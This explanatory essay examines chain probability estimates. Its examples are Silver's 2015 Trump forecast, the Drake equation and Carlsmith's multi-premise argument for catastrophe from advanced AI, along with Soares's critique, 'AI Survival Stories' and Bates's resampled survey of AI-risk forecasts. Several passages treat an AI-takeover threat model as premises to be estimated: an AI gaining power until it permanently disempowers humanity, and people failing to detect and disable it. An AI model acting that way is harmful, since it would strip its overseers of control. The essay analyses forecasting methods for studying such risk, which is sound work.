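A well-known warning against chain estimates comes from an election forecast. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his explanation that Trump had to survive six stages, from the early debates to the party convention. Silver assumed a 50 percent chance at each stage, which gives 1.6 percent when multiplied across all six. Morris (2016) recalled in *Fortune* that Silver still put Trump at 12 or 13 percent in early January 2016, about four months before Trump effectively won the nomination in May.

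All six steps were opinion. Grindley, in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, reports Silver's admission that his team had made a big mistake and that the early figures were "subjective odds", not the output of a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. With hindsight, Silver thought he should have started at 10 to 12 percent. Six equal stages would each need a probability of about 69 percent to produce that estimate. A modest increase at each stage, from 50 to 69 percent, multiplies the final estimate by about seven.

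NECSI, a research institute for complex systems, objected that Silver had treated the stages as independent coin tosses, although every candidate faces difficulties. If each of the seventeen prominent Republicans in the race had faced six stages, with a 50 percent chance of passing each, their chances of winning the nomination would have added up to 27 percent, even though the party was certain to nominate someone.

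In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to argue against this style of reasoning in general. His main objection is that people multiply probabilities without properly conditioning each one on the success of the earlier stages. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 competing for delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won everything up to March. Even people who know they should condition on earlier successes find it hard to update enough on a success they are only imagining. Yudkowsky also argues that chains often leave out alternative routes, though he did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list.

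A small model shows how large the conditioning error can be. Suppose there was a one-third chance in 2015 that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and a two-thirds chance that he was a weak one, with a 30 percent chance. His overall chance at the first stage is then 50 percent, exactly as Silver assumed. But every success makes it more likely that he is strong:

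| Stage | Chance that he is strong, given success so far | Chance of passing this stage | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 82% | 79% | 26% |
| 4 | 93% | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% | 20% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | 18% |

The total is 18 percent, eleven times the result of multiplying six 50 percent chances. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance of the nomination. Silver's numbers would have implied 25 percent at that point, while this model gives 79 percent. Different starting values would give different totals, and one surprising result cannot prove that 2 percent was unreasonable. Yudkowsky accepted that a low initial probability might not have been crazy. His stronger evidence is the rise to 74 percent, which independent stages with 50 percent chances cannot explain.

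Yudkowsky named a worse example, a chain of about 30 steps by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. It estimated the chance of success for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along, as a footnote explained. He had considered alternative routes, such as reviving the body itself, which he gave less than a 0.1 percent chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He was also not a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

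Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failing for unnamed reasons, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine several successes and fully absorb what they would imply. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely too, but nobody can search for such explanations across 30 steps.

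Kaufman defended the method by pointing to conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a process with several steps. He says these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. But a shop can calculate its payment rate from customers who filled a basket, so that rate is already conditional on the earlier step. Nobody can do the same for an AI chain, because nobody can collect data from worlds in which the first four of Carlsmith's premises have come true.

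Later defenders of the method point out that the chain rule is a theorem, so dividing an event into stages is not itself a fallacy. The mistakes are treating optional stages as necessary and giving later stages numbers that ignore earlier ones. That defence is correct, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's psychological claim, and whether splitting improves people's estimates is a question for experiments. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggests making any hidden factor that links several steps a premise of its own. In Silver's case, Carlsmith would ask directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, while allowing for the chance that Trump could win without being one. The tables above do this for candidate strength and for the speed of AI progress.

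### Must catastrophe be the conjunction?

Carlsmith's chain requires six things to go wrong. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with models in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. Soares argues that Carlsmith's answer came largely from the choice of form. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith got about 5 percent with both versions, and Soares noticed that this is close to the geometric mean of those two figures.

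Carlsmith had also rephrased his argument positively, asking how likely humanity is to avoid each of six problems. Soares was not reassured, because avoiding any one of them is then enough for survival, and moderate probabilities give a chance of survival of up to 63 in 64. He proposed another chain, in which survival requires all of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes safety seriously. Moderate probabilities such as 50, 75 and 60 percent then give only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He chose these numbers to show that equally moderate probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions, not as his own estimates.

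Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report objected that the premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity. Safety requires that no developer ever deploy such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding it, the chance that all 20 avoided it would be only 36 percent. A very high probability of disaster may therefore be reasonable for a step, even if it sounds overconfident.

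Carlsmith accepted that his report could have emphasised this state more, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions, such as the misuse of safe AI. He replied to Soares that some claims really are conjunctive, and that multiplying small probabilities is right for a prediction such as that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He considered three premises close to the minimum for his own argument: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it. He also questioned whether survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity had a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one was missing, and was sure to survive when all three held, its overall chance would be 46 percent instead of 22.5 percent.

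Multiplying a chain of premises can still give a high estimate. Soares gave Carlsmith's six premises 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He got 77 percent with the three-premise version, and took the gap as a sign that he too was underrating the later steps. The other reviewer's six numbers gave 30 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely each premise is, and the form of the argument matters mainly because it influences those judgements. Carlsmith's own numbers do not rise steadily along the chain, unlike those in the Trump model. That might mean he conditioned too little on the earlier steps, or that premises 3 and 5 are harder to satisfy than the others.

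*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from survival and describes four ways humanity might be safe over the next few thousand years: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, its goals are compatible with human survival, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent. An optimist who gives each a 90 percent chance gets 0.01 percent, and a pessimist who gives each 10 percent gets 66 percent. The two differ by a factor of 9 on the chance that each protection fails and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction, so disagreements still compound when the estimate starts from survival.

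The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using both kinds of chain. A list of routes to destruction may leave some out, so it gives a lower bound on the risk, and a list of routes to survival gives an upper bound for the same reason. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is a useful consistency check, but the bounds account only for omitted routes. If the estimates for the listed steps are biased, the true risk can lie outside the bounds.

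In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle that their model gives an upper bound on the risk. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. They think an unlisted reason is possible but unlikely, so they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. But people know from experience why friends miss parties, and they have no experience with extremely powerful AI.

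### What indifference implies

An analyst with no evidence about a step might assign it 50 percent and regard that as neutral. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how unstable the result is, using the four protections of Cappelen and colleagues. The fourth protection, detecting and disabling dangerous systems, would probably rely on AI itself. If AI's goals are not compatible with ours, those methods are unavailable. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need trustworthy AI and methods that do not, and treats them as equally likely. Once alignment has failed, only half of the original 50 percent remains, so oversight fails with a probability of 75 percent:

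0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4 percent

This is 1.5 times the original 6.25 percent. Grossi then adds a third category, oversight that works by banning powerful AI, which is also unavailable if a ban has already failed. That leaves only a third of the 50 percent and raises the risk to 10.4 percent.

The estimate can also fall. Suppose the analyst adds a fifth protection to cover all the survival routes that nobody has thought of, and gives it a 50 percent chance of failing, like the other four. The risk falls to 3.1 percent. If that category contains four separate routes, each with a 50 percent chance of failing, the risk is 0.39 percent instead. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown routes any number or range, and so probably none for the total.

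Grossi's upward revisions are open to challenge because Cappelen and colleagues defined their fourth probability as conditional on the earlier failures. A careful 50 percent would therefore already exclude methods that need trustworthy AI. Grossi also admits that his calculation relies on a controversial principle, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one of them. His exercise shows why it is controversial, since the same ignorance leads to anything from 0.39 to 10.4 percent, a factor of 27, depending on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. A 50 percent step is an opinion like any other, and multiplying several of them makes the risk estimate depend on the choice of categories.

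Grossi also argues that a failed protection can weaken the next one. He suggests that funding for nuclear research dried up after accidents such as Chernobyl, which slowed the arrival of safer reactor designs. An attempt to ban powerful AI could have a similar effect. If research funding collapsed and somebody built the technology anyway, people would have to control it with outdated methods. A chain estimate would then need the probability that oversight works after a ban has failed, which even careful tests of today's oversight methods don't measure.

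## The Drake equation as a test case

The Drake equation is probably the longest-running estimate that multiplies measured factors by guesses. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake called a meeting about communicating with civilisations on other planets. To organise the discussion, he wrote the number of civilisations that we could detect in our galaxy today, N, as a product of seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

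The table defines each factor, and its last column gives the uncertainty, in orders of magnitude, that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) assigned to it in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity that could be from 1 to 1,000 is uncertain by three orders of magnitude.

| Factor | Meaning | Uncertainty (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 0.9 |
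| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | Less than 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star that has planets | About 2 |
| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets on which life starts | 200 |
| f_i | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | 3 |
| f_c | Fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable | 2 |
| L | Years for which such a civilisation stays detectable | 8.3 |

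Each fraction assumes that the earlier conditions hold, as the steps of a chain estimate do. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, call the equation the most famous use of this rule in astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. The other factors turn the fractions into a count. Multiplying all the factors before L gives the number of new civilisations per year, and multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at the same time. If a new civilisation appears every 1,000 years and stays detectable for 10,000, we should expect ten at any moment.

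N can also be less than 1. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020) gives the example of civilisations that arise ten million years apart and last two million years each. The galaxy then contains a civilisation only a fifth of the time, so N is 0.2.

### What astronomers have measured

When Drake wrote the equation, astronomers could reasonably estimate only R. Surveys of planets around other stars have since supplied the next two factors. Nearly every star has planets, and about one star in five has a planet at a distance where water could be liquid. Prantzos combines the three factors and gets roughly one new habitable planet in our galaxy every ten years. He thinks later work might change this figure by a factor of a few. He counts only stars similar to the Sun. Including red dwarfs, which are far more common but may be too violent for life, would raise the number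 of planets ten- or twentyfold.

These measurements put an upper limit on N. Even if every habitable planet produced a civilisation, the galaxy would hold only about 0.1 × L of them, or 1,000 if each stayed detectable for 10,000 years. N could still be far lower, because no observation sets a minimum for the fraction of planets that produce a civilisation.

Some of the precision comes from a choice of definition. Estimates of n_e range from more than 1, among people who count icy moons, to less than one in a trillion, among people who think planets truly like Earth are very rare. Sandberg and colleagues narrow this to about two orders of magnitude by counting any rocky planet at the right distance from its star. Whatever else life requires then becomes part of f_l. An analyst can always make a step look well measured by moving its difficult part into the next step, but the product is just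 as uncertain.

### The origin of life decides the spread

Most people who use the equation enter a single number for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published results for N, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, a span of 11 orders of magnitude. Nearly two-thirds were above 100. If N were that high, it would be puzzling that we have found no other civilizations. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?"

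An invented example in the paper shows how single numbers can create such a puzzle. In it, the chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If all nine take their midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. We should then expect 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because several low draws can make the product tiny.

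For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor at random from its published estimates, a method forecasters have since applied to AI. This gave a 30 percent chance that N is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

Next, they replaced the published estimates with their own ranges. Six of the factors could lie anywhere within ranges spanning one to eight orders of magnitude. For the origin of life, they began with the expected number of times life would start on a habitable planet while conditions allow. They gave this number a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so about 95 percent of the probability lies within a range of 200 orders of magnitude. This number determines the fraction f_l. If it is 0.001, for example, about one planet in a thousand has life.

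In this simulation, N had a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. The probability that N is below 1 was 52 percent, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was nearly 38 percent.

When factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, so we can use these ranges to calculate each factor's share of the variance in the logarithm of N. The origin of life accounts for more than 99 percent. The three factors that astronomers can measure, R, f_p and n_e, together account for less than 0.1 percent.

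Sandberg and colleagues also fixed every factor except f_l at the most optimistic value in the literature, with no uncertainty, and still got a 41 percent chance that N is below 1. We can roughly reproduce this by hand. At the top of the ranges in their simulation, the other six factors multiply to a trillion (10¹²), so N is below 1 only if life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in a trillion. That is 12 orders of magnitude below the median, or only 0.24 standard deviations, because the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. About 41 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point.

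The 41 percent therefore depends on the choice of 50. If the median and the other factors stay where they are in this calculation, other choices give:

| Standard deviation for the origin of life | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|
| 100 orders of magnitude | 45% |
| 50 | 41% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

We can't tell which row is right by looking through a telescope, so Sandberg and colleagues based their choice on chemistry. They thought the length of time suitable conditions might last on a planet was uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude, and the amount of material life could start in by at least 20. Most of the uncertainty is about how often that material would produce life. Here they drew on an old puzzle about proteins, the long molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. If a protein of moderate size moved through possible shapes at random, it would take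 more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to reach the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to do so. Before life began, there was no evolution, and any substitute for it is speculative.

This argument makes an extremely rare origin of life conceivable, but it does not measure how rare the origin is. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their distributions required judgement calls. They tried to choose values that worked against their own case. They considered 200 orders of magnitude conservative, and they set the median at one start per planet, a high rate. Raising that median by another ten orders of magnitude would lower the 41 percent figure only to 33 percent. Most rows of the table support their main point that anyone this unsure about one factor cannot be confident that the galaxy contains other civilisations. The 52 percent figure is much less secure,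 because it depends on a judgement about how wide the uncertainty is.

Evidence about the final product can still help estimate its weakest factor. Sandberg and colleagues updated their distributions on the fact that nobody has detected another civilisation. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy rose from 52 percent to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on how easily they assumed we would notice one. The median of f_l fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median of L fell by at most slightly more than half. Finding no one is evidence only that the product is probably small, so it most lowers the factor whose distribution extended to the lowest values.

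### A threshold for the unknown step

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, used the planet surveys without guessing the biological factors. They asked how improbable a technological species would have to be for humanity to be the only one that has ever existed. Because the question covers all of history, L, the length of time civilisations last, drops out of the equation. This removed a judged step with eight orders of magnitude of uncertainty, but it meant they no longer asked whether other civilisations exist now.

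They merged the remaining factors into two. N_ast is the number of planets in habitable zones, and f_bt is the "bio-technical" probability that such a planet ever produces a technological species. The expected number of technological species in the history of the observable universe is then:

A = N_ast × f_bt

With 2 × 10²² stars and 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star, N_ast is 4 × 10²¹. Dividing a chosen value of A by N_ast gives the corresponding value of f_bt, which Frank and Sullivan call the "pessimism line".

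Two values for this line have been published. The abstract in the journal *Astrobiology* gives about 10⁻²⁴, while NASA's article about the result, *Are We Alone in the Universe?*, gives 10⁻²². Both use the same number of planets, but the abstract sets A to 0.01, meaning that a hundred reruns of cosmic history would produce only one technological species, and the NASA article sets A to 1.

If planets are independent of each other, the chance that at least one besides Earth has produced a technological species is 1 − e^(−A):

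| A | f_bt | Chance that we are not the first or only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1% |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻²² | 63% |
| 3 | 7.5 × 10⁻²² | 95% |

So 10⁻²² is the better threshold for the claim that others have probably existed. At 10⁻²⁴ we would almost certainly be alone. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed this out in a footnote to his blog post *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials was pulled out of thin air* (2016). He suspected that Frank and Sullivan had added the factor of 0.01 to be cautious, but it has the opposite effect.

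His post was a reply to Frank's op-ed "Yes, There Have Been Aliens", published in the *New York Times* on 10 June 2016. Frank wrote that other civilisations had "almost certainly existed at some point in cosmic history", and that the pessimism needed to doubt this "borders on the irrational".

Andersen (2016) objected in *Fancy Math Can't Make Aliens Real* that Frank had bundled several great leaps in evolution into one unknown number and then skipped over it. Simple cells existed for two billion years before complex ones appeared, apparently only once, and only one species on Earth has ever built spaceships. Each leap might have been extremely unlikely. We can't judge how likely they were from Earth's history, because it would look the same whether we were alone or one civilisation among trillions.

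The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel made a similar argument in an article published in *Forbes* and on Big Think. He agreed that the universe has had about 10²² chances to produce a species like ours, but argued that the probability of success on each chance might be 10⁻³, 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰, and that there are no data to choose between them. Häggström found 10⁻¹⁰⁰ plausible as well.

Frank answered Andersen and Siegel the following month in *Were There Aliens Before Us?*, an essay for the American public broadcaster NPR. He withdrew the word "irrational" and agreed that the only empirically valid claim was the location of the line. He still thought the line puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes we are unique. He pointed out that if life, intelligence and technology each had a one-in-a-million chance, f_bt would be 10⁻¹⁸ and the universe would still have produced about 10,000 civilisations.

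Frank's best example is the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument that evolution must pass through a series of very improbable steps. With ten such steps, Carter calculated a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and concluded that we are surely unique in the visible universe. Frank's line shows that this number was far too large to support that conclusion, since it would imply about a hundred civilisations. A well-measured factor can therefore refute a particular claim even when the other factor is unknown.

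His claim about the burden of proof is weaker. We can't work out how often technological civilizations have arisen from the number of planets without knowing the chance that one arises on each planet. The planet surveys set a threshold for that chance, f_bt, but did not show whether it lies above or below the threshold. It could fall below even if no single step were absurdly improbable, since twenty-two successive steps with a 10 percent chance each multiply to 10⁻²².

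The same division works for an AI chain. Suppose good data confirmed Carlsmith's figures of 65 and 80 percent for his first two premises, and a government would act if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 10 percent. The first two premises multiply to 52 percent, so the other four would have to multiply to more than 19 percent for the government to act. Carlsmith's own numbers for those four multiply to just under 10 percent, while Soares's multiply to about 81 percent. The data would narrow their disagreement to whether the last four premises multiply to more than 19 percent, but would not resolve it.

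### Later evidence on the origin of life

Life began early in Earth's history, but this may be only weak evidence that life starts easily and f_l is high, because of a selection effect. Evolution took about four billion years to produce observers, and Earth may remain habitable for only about another billion. If evolution is usually that slow, observers will nearly always find that life began early on their planet, even if it never begins on most planets.

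Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, examined how much of the evidence remains after allowing for this. They used Bayesian inference, which uses data to update a prior, the probability distribution held before seeing the data. They found that the answer depended mostly on the choice of prior. Life's early start was some evidence that life is common, but it was also compatible with an arbitrarily low probability of life arising.

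Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, avoids choosing a prior for the rate by comparing only two hypotheses: that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions, or that it usually takes much longer than a planet remains habitable. In most cases the odds in favour of a quick start are at least T/(2t), where T is the total time for which Earth supports life and t is the time from the first oceans to the first sign of life. Kipping takes T to be 5.3 billion years:

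| Earliest sign of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil structures | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all life today | 4.2 | 0.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last row, which relies on a recent genetic study, is the first to pass 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence. Kipping warns that the date may prove wrong and that conditions like Earth's may be rare.

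The simulation by Sandberg and colleagues puts half its weight on rates below one start of life per planet. Applying Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 would reduce that half to about 7 percent and lower the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52 percent to roughly 16 percent. These results depend on giving the two halves equal weight at the start. Someone who initially thought a slow start a thousand times more likely than a quick one would still think it 77 times more likely. The evidence also cannot distinguish one slow rate from another. Observers exist only where life started in time, whether it starts on one planet in a thousand or one in 10¹⁰⁰, so the distribution keeps its long tail of very low rates.

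In October 2026, Brewer and colleagues also concluded that life's early start does not rule out a very low probability of life arising. They attribute an optimistic result from 2002 largely to a prior that unintentionally favoured frequent life.

Other researchers treat the existence of life on Earth as evidence. Daniel Whitmire argues in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) that we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it began, just as we judge a coin by how likely its run of heads was before anyone tossed it. Baak and Snoek (2026) apply this idea to the simulation in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*. They exclude values below 0.051 for the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe, because such values would imply less than a 5 percent chance of even one. In their version, the chance that we are alone falls from 26 to 2.4 percent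 for the observable universe and from 48 to 32 percent for the galaxy.

Their starting figures of 26 and 48 percent are lower than the original 38 and 52 percent. If they entered the standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, it would be only 22 orders of magnitude, which would account for roughly this difference. Changing the units of the distribution for one opinion step can thus move the result by as much as 12 percentage points.

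Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed. Brewer and colleagues find that our existence is evidence only against probabilities so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere, including in regions too distant for us to see. If the whole universe is much larger than the observable part, one civilisation somewhere would be unsurprising even at a far lower probability, and the limit of 0.051 no longer follows.

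David Kipping and Geraint Lewis argued in 2024 that 50 percent is one of the least plausible values for f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life starts, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024). They compare it to dropping an unknown compound into a series of vessels of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, and it would be odd if it dissolved in half. By the same reasoning, life probably starts on almost every suitable planet or on almost none. Spiegel and Turner write that a single case of life that arose independently of ours, on Earth or elsewhere, could settle which is true, and would be much stronger evidence than anything in the record of our own origins.

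## What the spread does to the headline number

The spread of a chain estimate also affects which single number an analyst should report. In the Drake simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, the mean of 27 million civilisations, taken alone, could suggest that the galaxy is crowded, while the median of 0.32 could suggest that it is probably empty. Chains about AI have a much narrower spread, but in one widely discussed case the choice of average still changed the result by a factor of six.

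### Mean and median of a product

If the steps' errors are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the steps' means, however uncertain each step is, but the median is usually lower. For a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of e^(s²/2), where s is the log spread. A step with a median of 0.1 and a log spread of 0.8 therefore has a mean of 0.138. For the four-step example, s² is 1.30 and the factor is 1.92, so the median is 0.72 percent and the mean is 1.4 percent.

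The gap widens quickly as the spread grows. Here the mean stays at 1.4 percent throughout:

| Total log spread | Median | Chance that the product is below its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35% | 54% |
| 1.14 | 0.72% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.19% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.015% | 93% |

An analyst therefore has to know whether each opinion is a median or a mean. Someone who thinks 0.1 is equally likely to be too high or too low has given a median, while someone who would accept a bet at 10 percent has given a mean. If all four numbers are medians, the chain's mean is 1.4 percent. If they are all means, the chain's mean is 0.72 percent and its median is 0.38 percent. So if Carlsmith's six probabilities are the odds at which he would bet, his total of about 5 percent needs no correction for spread, unless his errors are correlated.

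### Shuffling the answers of 42 people

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), by the health economist Alex Bates (Froolow online), applies Sandberg and colleagues' method to Carlsmith's chain. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15 percent, assuming advanced AI is invented. The fund had said that an estimate as low as 3 percent would change its direction.

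Bates surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest by assuming that advanced AI would be invented, dropping the 2070 deadline and separating loss of control from deliberate misuse.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
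|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
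| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer took a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the six numbers. About 51 percent of the products were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) was 9.65 percent. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent, a geometric mean of odds. To calculate this, an analyst converts each of n probabilities p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of their product, and converts the result back to a probability.

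Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. He argued that low and high draws do not cancel out. Four draws of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and even a sixth draw of 100 percent cannot raise that. This correctly describes a typical run, but the mean is unaffected because a few very high products balance the many low ones. One reader pointed out that finding the mean did not require a simulation, since multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps should give the same answer. Bates got 9.74 percent this way and attributed the small difference from the simulation's mean to missing survey answers.

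The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes from a change in the order of the calculation. Bates got 18.7 percent by averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying the averages, and 1.6 percent by multiplying first and then averaging. The order can make a large difference when the average is a geometric mean of odds. Suppose a chain has two steps, and at each step half the respondents say 1 percent and half say 99 percent. Each step averages 50 percent, whether by arithmetic mean or geometric mean of odds, so the averages multiply to 25 percent. Multiplying a randomly drawn answer from each step instead gives four equally likely products: 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 and 98 percent. Their arithmetic mean is still 25 percent, but their geometric mean of odds is 2.6 percent. Bates acknowledged under the post that he had changed his method partway through, and said he wanted to highlight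 the discrepancy.

Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Which average a decision-maker should use

Several readers objected that only the arithmetic mean gives fair betting odds. Suppose your chance of winning a game is either 1 percent or 49 percent, and you think the two are equally likely. You are offered a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The arithmetic mean is 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of odds, which gives 9 percent, you would refuse the bet.

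The simulation results conflict with the headline figure in the same way. The risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be the headline 1.6 percent.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean. He defended it as a way of pooling forecasts because it treats 99 percent and 99.99 percent as very different opinions, while an arithmetic mean barely distinguishes them. He also thought the argument about averages was a distraction, since any single number hides the distribution and can mislead people who base decisions on it.

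The defence works for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. But Bates described his 5,000 products as worlds we might live in, and the overall probability of an event across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of its probabilities in those worlds. A geometric mean is also very sensitive to the lowest answers. A single 0 percent would make it zero, so Bates replaced every 0 with 1 percent. When he removed the lowest tenth of the answers, his headline figure rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

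The choice between median and mean matters even when an estimate doesn't multiply any steps together. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* includes survey answers from 1,321 AI researchers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

### Keeping each person's answers together

Bates also assumed, by shuffling the answers, that a person's answers to different questions are unrelated. Suppose one respondent gives 10 percent for each of six steps and another gives 99 percent for each. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If a computer shuffles their answers, each step averages 54.5 percent and the product averages 2.6 percent, because only one shuffled forecast in 64 takes all six answers from the second respondent.

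Bates had called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". At a reader's suggestion, the shuffled forecasts were compared with the respondents' own products. Using the respondents' own products raised the arithmetic mean from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent and the geometric mean from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. Bates did not think this difference was large enough to invalidate an estimate that was uncertain by an order of magnitude. But the arithmetic mean, which is the number that matters for a bet, nearly doubled and came close to the 18.7 percent he started with.

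Shuffling people's answers could be right if the answers are correlated only because some people are pessimistic about everything. But it destroys information if the answers are correlated because the same facts make several steps more likely. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem in their model of cyberattacks by taking all the factors in each simulated case from a single expert.

### One chain, and the order of events

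When Bates searched for models with explicit steps and probabilities, he found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews that kept its structure. Readers raised Soares's objection that this structure favours low answers, and said Bates should have averaged over several kinds of model. Bates replied that anyone who preferred another structure should publish it with numbers. He agreed that his conclusions applied only to loss of control, not to AI catastrophe in general. Merging some premises to leave four had barely changed his geometric mean, but that check still used a version of Carlsmith's chain.

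In a second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, Bates changed the structure of Carlsmith's chain to account for timing. An AI catastrophe can happen only if nobody has first found a way to make AI safe and no other disaster has first destroyed civilisation. Bates used dates from his survey to model which of these three outcomes would come first. This lowered his estimate of the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

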